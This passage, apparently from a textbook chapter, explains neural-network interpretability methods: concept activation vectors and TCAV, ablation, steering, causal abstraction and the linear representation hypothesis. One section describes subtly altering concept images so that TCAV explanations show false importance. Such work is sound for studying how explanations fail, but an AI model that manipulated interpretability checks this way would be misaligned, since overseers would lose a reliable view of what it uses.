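A probe shows that a concept can be read from a layer. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether the concept also affects the network's answer, for example whether stripes make it more confident that a picture shows a zebra. Their method, Testing with CAVs (TCAV), represents the concept as a direction in the layer's activations, called a concept activation vector (CAV). To find it, they trained a linear classifier to separate the activations for examples of the concept from those for random images, and took the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary. Many later researchers instead use the difference between the two groups' average activations.

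For each picture of a zebra, TCAV computes the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations and takes its dot product with the CAV. The result is a directional derivative, which measures how fast the zebra score would rise if the activations moved slightly in the direction of stripes. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this derivative is positive.

With the difference (2, 1) from the stripes example as the CAV, three zebra pictures might give these results:

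| Gradient of the zebra score | Dot product with (2, 1) | Positive? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | Yes |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | Yes |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | No |

The TCAV score is 2/3. It ignores the size of the derivatives, so the second picture counts as much as the first. Because it is computed from gradients, it also measures only the effect of very small changes to the activation.

Any two sets of images will produce a CAV, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore trained each CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time. They used a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5, the score expected if the concept had no consistent effect. If half the runs scored 1 and the other half 0, the average would be 0.5 and they would reject the concept. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) replaces the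 fixed 0.5 with the average score of CAVs trained on random images alone.

The test guards against results that depend on a chance choice of random images, but the concept's own examples can stay the same in every run. If all the striped examples also show grass, all 500 CAVs may reflect grass as well as stripes, and the score can be highly significant because of the grass.

### Zebras, captions and retinas

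Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They found that stripes mattered for "zebra", red for "fire engine" and Siberian huskies for "dogsled". With only 30 pictures of each concept from an image search, they could show that arms mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. The method also exposed biases, such as a strong link between women and "apron". Dots seemed to matter for "zebra" in one layer, but that result failed the significance test.

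Many of these results use relative CAVs, which separate striped images from dotted and meshed images rather than from random ones. A high score then means that moving towards stripes and away from dots and mesh raises the zebra score, which is a narrower claim than saying that stripes matter.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution: Quantitative Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV)" checks its method against a known answer, using four networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture. In one training set the caption always named the right object, and in the others it was wrong at different rates. A network could learn to use the object, the caption or both. The researchers then tested each network on pictures without captions to find out which it used. If its accuracy stayed high, it had relied on the object.

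They then made one CAV for the object and another for the caption. For cabs, all four networks had relied mainly on the object, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the object's TCAV score rose as the training captions became less reliable. When 50 people judged from saliency maps whether the object or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. They did not see TCAV results, so the experiment doesn't show whether those would have helped.

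The medical test used a network that examines photographs of the retina and grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors look for and a low score to an irrelevant sign. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2. This fitted a known error, since the network often rated grade 1 cases as grade 2. The doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

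### Scores that change from run to run

*Adversarial TCAV* (2020) reported that results could vary considerably with the random seed, which determines the random images. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) measured this variation on images, text and tables, and in models that combine images with text. For each number of random examples from 10 to 300, they computed and compared 50 CAVs, then repeated the whole procedure ten times.

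With ten times as many random examples, the variance of the CAVs fell to about a tenth, as expected from statistical theory. But in most settings the variance of the TCAV score soon stopped falling. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline inputs, whose derivatives are close to zero. A tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of such a derivative, and the score depends only on signs.

If the second zebra picture in the example had a derivative of 0.05 in one run and −0.05 in the next, the TCAV score would fall from 2/3 to 1/3, even though the derivative had barely changed. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve that rises from 0 for very negative derivatives, through 0.5 at zero, to 1 for very positive ones. With the standard normal curve, the score would move only from 0.55 to 0.54.

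The two papers give different but compatible advice on how to use a fixed supply of random images, because they consider different versions of the TCAV score. For the original yes-or-no count, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the images among several runs and averaging the scores. They would use the whole supply for one CAV only if the direction itself is the goal, and would then favour the difference of averages, which gave the steadiest CAVs for a given computing time. Schnoor and colleagues recommend a single CAV for scores too, with a suitable smooth curve replacing the yes-or-no count. Assuming normally distributed derivatives, they show that this gives the same average result as several runs, with no more variance.

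### Layers and positions

A concept's measured influence can also differ between layers, and using more random images doesn't fix this. Nicolson and colleagues studied the problem with Elements, a set of generated pictures of shapes in which they controlled the colours, textures and positions that defined each class. For the class "solid red squares", the concept of a cross had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in another. The concept could be read from both layers, since classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer.

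They scored agreement between layers from 0, when the layers split evenly on whether a concept helped or hurt a class, to 1, when all agreed. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But 23% of the scores for Elements and 14% for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

Some disagreement between layers is expected because later layers transform the activations nonlinearly, so adding a fixed vector in one layer does not usually have the same effect as adding any fixed vector in the next. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that CAVs in different layers capture different parts of a concept, and they recommend testing several layers. *GCAV* (2025) instead proposes a single CAV for all layers, which gives one answer but could hide a real difference between them.

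A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the picture. TCAV treats a filter's activation at each position as a separate number, so the CAV can weight the same filter differently on the left and on the right. When Nicolson and colleagues used examples with stripes only on one side, the CAV's large weights were on that side too. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left scored high, while those for stripes on the right often scored no differently from random ones. An investigator can use such CAVs to test whether a network is sensitive to position. But if all the examples happen to show the concept in the same place, the CAV may depend on position without the investigator intending it.

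### Altered concept images

Because a CAV may rest on a few dozen examples, someone who can alter those examples can change the explanation without changing the network. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2021) subtly altered 40 striped images so that their activations moved towards the average for unrelated images. In one layer, the average size of the directional derivatives for zebras fell from 0.90 to 0.39.

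The researchers could also make an irrelevant concept look important. When they altered corgi pictures to push their activations towards those of a honeycomb texture, corgis seemed to matter for the class "honeycomb". Changes made for one network also worked on two others with different designs, so an attacker might not need access to the network under study. Even random noise lowered the figure for stripes and zebras from 0.90 to 0.62, which suggests that differences in image quality could distort a result by accident.

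A similar attack in *GCAV* made dots look important for zebras. The TCAV score for dots rose from 0.52 to 0.96 in one layer, and the average increase across layers was 62%. With a single CAV for all layers, the score still rose by 43%.

### Concepts that occur together

A CAV is named after the concept in its examples, but it may also represent other concepts. Nicolson and colleagues trained one network on Elements pictures in which every combination of colour and shape was equally likely, and another on pictures in which only triangles were red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were more alike in the second network than in the first, and red received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". Yet the second network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it probably did not rely on red. Its CAV for red also contained some of the direction for triangles.

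The choice of images without the concept also affects a CAV. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and made CAVs for clinical signs such as irregular blood vessels. When they used random images as the contrast, the classifiers behind these CAVs were only 50 to 65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. When they used images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60 to 75%. But the CAVs for regular and irregular vessels then resembled each other more than they resembled any other CAV, probably because both used the same contrast images.

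The TCAV scores nevertheless looked sensible. Irregular signs counted towards cancer, as a doctor would expect, and the scores for many signs were consistent across layers. But Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful scores. Someone who checked only whether the scores were plausible would have accepted them.

One possible fix is to make related CAVs less similar. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports that in photographs of celebrities, "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" often occur together and have very similar CAVs. Its proposed training method penalises CAVs that are not at right angles to each other. If the penalty is too strong, the CAVs are likely to stop matching their concepts.

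*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) analyses all the concepts at once. It measures how much a layer's activations vary across inputs and divides this variation among the concepts and the outcome the network predicts. When concepts overlap, it assigns the shared variation to the one that contributes most. It also reports how much variation remains unexplained, which can reveal that an important concept is missing from the list.

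Rane and colleagues tested ICON on a skin-cancer network that had never seen the circular view through a microscope lens. They added this artefact to the test images and gradually raised its correlation with melanoma to 0.94. The network could not have learned to use the artefact as a shortcut, and ICON gave it less than 1% of the total importance in the last two layers. A linear probe gave it up to 12%, with higher values as the correlation rose. Two kinds of CAV also overestimated its importance. When the researchers trained other networks on images with the artefact, ICON's estimate rose with how much each network relied on it.

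If a network uses two concepts that usually occur together, ICON's rule for shared variation may attribute part of one concept's influence to the other. Rane and colleagues therefore also ran independent checks when they applied ICON to brain scans, where nobody knew the right answer. They found that a network that distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60% accuracy was using sex as a shortcut, which the linear probe's scores had left unclear.

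## Does the network use the concept that was located?

A probe shows only that a concept can be read from a layer, and TCAV tests only the effect of very small changes to the activation. To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers make larger changes to the activation, run the rest of the network on the new values and compare the outputs.

### Three ways to change an activation

Ablation removes whatever an activation h contains along a direction v. If v has length 1, the formula is

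h′ = h − (h·v)v

In the earlier example, the average striped image had the activation h = (3, 2) and the stripes direction was (2, 1). Dividing that direction by its length, √5, gives v = (0.89, 0.45). Then h·v is 3.58, (h·v)v is (3.2, 1.6), and h′ is (−0.2, 0.4). The dot product of h′ with (2, 1) is −0.4 + 0.4 = 0, so h′ has no component along v.

A score of 0 does not mean "plain", however. The average plain image, (1, 1), scores 1.34 along v, so this ablation pushes the striped image well past the plain ones. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies a direction that separates languages inside a language model, instead uses

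h′ = h − ((h − μ)·v)v

where μ is an average activation. With μ = (2, 1.5), halfway between the two groups, the striped image moves to (2, 1.5).

Steering adds the direction instead of removing it:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the activation away from the concept. With α = √5, the striped image's activation moves from (3, 2) to (5, 3).

Interchange takes the new score from a second input. A researcher runs the network on a source input, notes its score along v, and gives that score to the activation of a base input:

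h′ = h_base + (h_source·v − h_base·v)v

If the base is a plain image at (1, 2) and the source is the striped image at (3, 2), then h′ is (2.6, 2.8). It has the same score along v as the striped image, and it matches the plain image at right angles to v. Researchers also call this activation patching, and they can copy a component's whole activation instead of only its score along one direction. For example, they might copy a component's activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris", that component helps recall where landmarks are.

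The three interventions test different things. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how language models represent whether an answer is correct, uses steering to test whether a direction can change the output and removal to test whether the network depends on it. A direction can pass only one of these tests. If a network stores two copies of a concept, steering one copy may change the answer even though removing that copy has no effect.

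Any large enough change to an activation will disturb the output, so each test also needs a control. *Steering the Language Axis* compares its results with the effects of random directions scaled to the same length. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one under study, so its effect shows how much of the disturbance is unrelated to the concept.

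### Removing what a probe can read

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from the last hidden layer of BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. Removing a single direction is rarely enough, because a new probe may find the property along another one. They therefore trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes on what was left until they did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the remaining activation. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

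Before any removal, BERT named the word correctly 94% of the time. This was easy because the word itself was visible in the sentence.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
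| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified the start and end of phrases with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the network may use it in an earlier layer. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the harm from removal was only about 0.09. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase-boundary result shows that probes can read a property the rest of the network doesn't need.

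The evidence that BERT uses parts of speech is good, because removing them did far more damage than removing random directions. The evidence is weaker for grammatical relations, because removing them took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which leaves almost nothing whichever directions are chosen. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell from 57% to 4.7% whether they removed the directions for grammatical relations or random ones.

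Removing one property can also remove others that are correlated with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT back the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its output stage. Accuracy returned to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%, so removing the relations had removed other information too. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, so a later layer could still use information about the property stored in another form.

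### Matching a network to an algorithm

While ablation tests one property at a time, causal abstraction tests a whole hypothesis about how the network reaches its answer. Researchers write the hypothesis as a short algorithm with named intermediate variables, then check whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents this as a protection against "just-so" stories, explanations unrelated to what happens inside the model.

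Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. For the base input (cat, cat) and (dog, fox), the left pair matches and the right one doesn't, so the answer is "no". In a source input that begins with (owl, hen), the left pair doesn't match. If that result replaces the base's left result, both results are "no match" and the algorithm answers "yes". A network that follows this algorithm should also switch to "yes" when researchers copy the activations that store the left result from the source run into the base run.

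Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score means every intervention has the same effect on the network as on the algorithm.

The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers have to search for it. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this purpose in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS rotates the activation space so that a few of the new coordinates hold the variable. It uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation until interchanges along those coordinates produce the answers the algorithm predicts. With DAS, they found perfect matches for equality between items and for entailment between words. The entailment match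 turned out to consist of smaller representations of the words' identities, so a perfect score for one variable does not rule out a more detailed account in terms of others.

### A pathway opened by the intervention

DAS looks for any direction that produces the desired output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that it can find one the network doesn't normally use. Their example is a network of three hidden neurons that copies its input x to its output. The hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected but is always 0, so the third normally carries the whole signal.

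An input of 1 gives the activation (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). An interchange along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two neurons equally, gives the first input the score of the second. This adds (2, 2, 0) to the first activation, making it (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if the input had been 5, even though the intervention didn't change the third neuron, which normally carries the signal. The two scores differed only because of the disconnected first neuron, but the intervention changed the output by activating the second neuron, which is normally dormant.

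Makelov and colleagues then found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to" should end with "Anna". The researchers used DAS to look for a direction that encoded which name came first, once in the neurons of an MLP block and once in the residual stream. Swapping this information should make the model prefer the wrong name.

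| What they interchanged | Fall in the preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The MLP result is suspicious because changing a single direction had a large effect, while changing all of the MLP's activations had almost none. At least three-quarters of the dimensions in the MLP's neuron activations do not affect what the block adds to the residual stream. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared. They accept the direction in the residual stream as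 a real representation of name order.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects sound directions. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron is the obvious right answer, but once they removed the part of its direction that the output ignores, the interchange raised the output only to 1.8 instead of 5. This result depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the interchange formula requires, the output rises to 5. The same happens with what remains of the misleading direction, so the rescaled test cannot distinguish the two in such a small network.

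Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that normal activations vary in dimensions that later layers ignore, so a direction the network really uses will often have a disconnected part too. They therefore regard the supposed illusions as facts about representations spread over many neurons. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in their small example, because rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions. They reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

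The two groups also disagree about whether the effect was large enough to need explaining. Wu and colleagues think that changing 4% of answers amounts to finding nothing. They point out that a model's preference for a name could fall by 50% when its confidence drops only from 50.5% to 50.25%. But GPT-2 started with a strong preference, with average odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7% fall in that preference would leave odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often contribute to the same signal, so one that shifts the odds this far deserves attention even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

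The groups agree about GPT-2 more than their labels would lead one to expect. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found the name order in the residual stream, with 70% accuracy, and hardly at all in the MLP.

### Alignments that fit any algorithm

DAS allows only rotations, so it assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that can produce it.

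The reason is easiest to see with an unlimited lookup table. Since no two inputs share an activation, the table can identify the input from the activation, look up the answer the algorithm would give after the intervention, and supply an activation that makes the network give that answer. The table produces the match, so the match is not evidence of how the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such alignments can also be learned in practice, using Pythia language models and the same task of completing a sentence with the right name. When they replaced the rotation with a small neural network, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on models whose weights were still random. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models too small to do the task. In a simple network trained on the matching-pairs task, rotations had made the intermediate results seem easier to find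 in early layers than in the third, but this difference disappeared with the more flexible maps.

Rotations gave more believable results for the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested. Their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training and came close to perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but cannot justify it formally, and rotations too sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did. Control tasks revealed the same trade-off in probes.

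Testing on new examples is a partial safeguard. The flexible alignments failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. Wu and colleagues make a related criticism of another experiment by Makelov and colleagues, which searched for a direction using one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction found that way may only return one stored answer.

Restricting the search to linear maps has had little downside so far, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which identifies no pretrained language model that stores such a variable nonlinearly. But the restriction does not guarantee a sound result. *Parasite Features* (November 2026) reports that some linear maps more flexible than rotations link unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable researchers are looking for. In one case, the gender of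 a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

### Steering character and emotion

Researchers have also used interventions to change broader behaviour. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for character traits in a language model. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, their method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It subtracts the average activations for responses that don't show the trait from the average for responses that do, like the simplest CAV. Without retraining the model, developers can add the vector to strengthen the trait or subtract it to suppress the trait. They can also monitor the model's score along the vector. Later work combined ten such vectors, one for each end of the five personality dimensions that psychologists often use.

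In April 2026 Anthropic reported 171 representations of emotion concepts in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, including curiosity, frustration and desperation. These representations followed the emotional tone of the conversation, and steering them changed the model's behaviour. That change is evidence that the model uses the concepts, which a probe alone could not show. Anthropic called them "functional emotions" and did not claim that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares them with emotions in people and animals and finds only a partial resemblance. They affect the model's output, but they don't reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions as biological emotions do.

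Steering works better for some concepts than for others. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings that success often depends more on the examples used to make the steering vector than on the model. It proposes that a vector will steer reliably if activations with the concept are clearly separated from those without it.

### Other reasons an intervention can succeed

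An intervention may work because it pushes activations outside their normal range, where later layers respond in ways they never would to a real input. In *Steering the Language Axis*, a strength of 1 corresponds to the average distance between two languages, and the tests used strengths up to 30. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that steering along a straight line tended to produce predictions unlike the target distribution.

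*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) shows how to check whether an intervention works only by disrupting the network in general. The study looked for where Google's Gemma 3 stores its confidence in an answer. Copying an activation at one token position in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while doing the same at the next position recovered −1.4%, or no recovery. The interventions moved the activations about equally far from normal at both positions, and the activations' lengths stayed within the model's normal range. General disruption would have affected both positions, so it cannot explain the difference.

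Steering can also make particular words more likely without affecting anything we would call a concept. The vector a researcher adds to the residual stream can remain there until the unembedding, which scores each token by a dot product. Suppose a "joy" vector of length 1 has a dot product of 0.5 with the direction for the token "happy". Ignoring the later layers and the final rescaling, steering with α = 4 raises that token's score by 2, which multiplies its odds against any unaffected token by about 7. The text will sound more joyful even if no later layer has used the vector. A change in the model's choice of action, in an answer with no emotional words, is therefore better evidence that the network uses the concept than a change in tone. Researchers could also remove the part of the vector that points towards emotional words and test whether the rest still affects the model's behaviour.

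Successful steering also doesn't single out one direction. In the cat classifier from the first section, the score was 2e + 0g, where e stood for pointed ears and g for grass. Steering along (1, 0) raises the score by 2, and so does steering along (1, 5), which is mostly grass, because the classifier ignores grass. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that large language models have many such ignored directions, so countless vectors produce the same output. In tests with five traits and two families of models, adding a component at right angles to a steering vector made no detectable difference to behaviour.

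*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that successful steering shows only that a direction can be used to control the output. To claim that the model itself represents the concept this way, researchers also need evidence that the direction works on new kinds of input, affects little besides the concept, and combines sensibly with the model's other computations.

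Trait vectors do not fully meet the first of these conditions. Researchers usually extract them while the model is acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* also extracted them from models prompted to play other characters, and found that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed with the character. As the vectors changed, so did how well they steered behaviour and how well probes detected the trait.

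## Is a concept always a straight direction?

Linear probes, CAVs and steering vectors all treat a concept as a straight direction in activation space. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which Chris Olah split into two claims in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). One is that concepts combine by addition, so a network represents two features at once by adding their vectors. The other is that intensity is length, so a stronger feature has a longer vector in the same direction. Together they give

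h = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ

where h is the activation, each v is one feature's direction and each s is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. If French has the direction (1, 0) and politeness (0, 1), a mildly polite French sentence might have the activation (1, 1) and an extremely polite one (1, 4). Length can also reflect confidence. In Olah's example, a text that probably refers to Monday, but might not, tends to produce a shorter Monday vector.

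The hypothesis goes further than the claim that linear probes can read many concepts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where a layer stores features as directions, from linear accessibility, where linear probes can read them. A layer can have the first without the second. Suppose a network has m features, of which at most k are active at once. Classical results imply that roughly a constant times k × log(m/k) dimensions are enough to store them all as directions, if later computation can recover them nonlinearly. For a million features with ten active at once, that is about 115 times the constant. These results do not guarantee that a linear probe could read the features.

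Smith (2024), in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. One counterexample would refute the strong version, but hardly anything could refute the weak one. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, therefore argue that a testable claim has to specify the model, the layer, the concept and the data.

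### Evidence for straight directions

The idea became popular through word vectors, lists of numbers that early language programs learned for each word. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to "queen", as if one direction led from male to female. GloVe, a set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

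Later researchers found linear directions for sentiment, truthfulness and the latitude and longitude of places. An experiment with the board game Othello shows that a linear probe's success can depend on how the concept is defined. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a model that had learned from records of games. Probes for black and white stones were 62 to 75% accurate, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. If the model represents stones relative to the player about to move, a black stone switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn, so no fixed direction represents black. Someone who had tested only the colours might have concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

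Some relations still have no known direction. Lee and colleagues describe a study in which researchers found linear representations for relations between words that often occur together, such as a country and its capital, but not for rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) also made a theoretical argument in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They defined linear representation formally in terms of both probing and steering, and showed that a suitable way of measuring angles unites the definitions. But their proof covers only the last layer, where the unembedding takes dot products with the vector. Steering for sentiment works best in the middle layers, and the model still does nonlinear computation after them.

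### Seven days on a circle

A circle is the simplest shape that does not fit on one direction. If a network places the days of the week at equal angles around a circle of radius 1, they have these scores along two directions at right angles:

| Day | Along (1, 0) | Along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
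| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The two scores together identify each day exactly, but neither puts the week in order. Along (1, 0), Tuesday ties with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday and Thursday with Friday. Along (0, 1), the order is Saturday, Sunday, Friday, Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday. No other direction works, because the score along any direction rises around one half of the circle and falls around the other. The score can rise on at most four of the seven steps from one day to the next, but it would have to rise on six to put the week in order.

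Addition fails on the circle too. Monday plus Wednesday is (0.78, 0.97), which points exactly at Tuesday and is 1.25 times as long.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles for days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also gave a test for whether a two-dimensional feature is really two simpler ones. A feature is reducible if rotating the axes can split it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or parts that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. A circle can't be split in either way, because one coordinate limits what the other can be.

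To test whether models use the circles, they set problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49, and Llama 3 8B solved 29. They then replaced a day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation. GPT-2 solved only 8 of the 49 problems even though it has the circle, so having the circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

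This refutes the strong hypothesis if every feature must have a single direction. It is less of a problem for linear methods, because the circle lies in a plane and two linear readings locate each day. Engels and colleagues accept this and call their features linear in that sense. They propose keeping the sum of features but allowing each feature to occupy several dimensions.

### Moving along a curve

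Some of these shapes are open curves. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text of fixed width. The model has to track how many characters the line already contains, though it receives only tokens. It represents the count as a position along a curve that spans a few dimensions. Attention then twists the curve, which helps the model compare the count with the line's width. The last step is linear, since a flat boundary separates the cases where the next word fits from those where it doesn't.

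Whether a concept is curved matters more for steering a network than for reading its activations. In May 2026, Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* described a small network that predicts the next image of a car on a hill. Its activations for different positions of the car lie along a curve. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up and down the hill. Steering in a straight line between two points on the curve produced garbled images or made the car jump to another place.

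The circle of days shows why. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre, where there is no day. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the straight line in Llama 3.1 8B with a smooth curve fitted through the average activations for the seven days. Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and an unrelated word was sometimes more likely than any single day. Distances along the curve also matched differences between the model's answers better than straight-line distances did. The improvement was large for people's ages (a correlation of 0.999 against 0.36) but smaller for weekdays (0.99 against 0.89).

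There is also evidence that models calculate with such shapes. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) includes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found a general-purpose addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that operates on circular representations of numbers.

A curve drawn through the average activations for the seven days does not show that the model uses the points between them. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day's activation towards its neighbours, which suggested a continuous circle of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this, also on Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Steering along the circle barely changed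 the hour the model predicted for a train, but steering along the part of the early–late difference that lies off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

They also steered around the circle at layer 2, where the model has only begun to process the day. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Wurgaft and colleagues had seen smoother changes because they steered at layer 28, close to the output. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, the activations clustered around the seven days, with none in between.

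The result partly supports the original hypothesis. When Gupta and colleagues made the day in a sentence less certain, the activation moved mainly inwards or outwards along that day's own direction, which fits Olah's claim about intensity. The days still have a circular order, and swapping one for another changes the model's arithmetic, but a point half-way between Monday and Tuesday may not represent anything in the model.

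### Tokens stored by size

Linear probes still work when a concept lies on a circle or curve, because they can read the coordinates. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found a case where linear probes fail, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained small recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single running vector, to memorise and repeat a sequence. The smallest networks gave each position in the sequence its own scale instead of its own direction.

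A simplified version has two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The network stores the first token at full size and the second at a tenth of that size, then adds them:

| Sequence | Activation | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| BB | (0, 1.1) | B |
| BA | (0.1, 1) | A |
| AB | (1, 0.1) | B |
| AA | (1.1, 0) | A |

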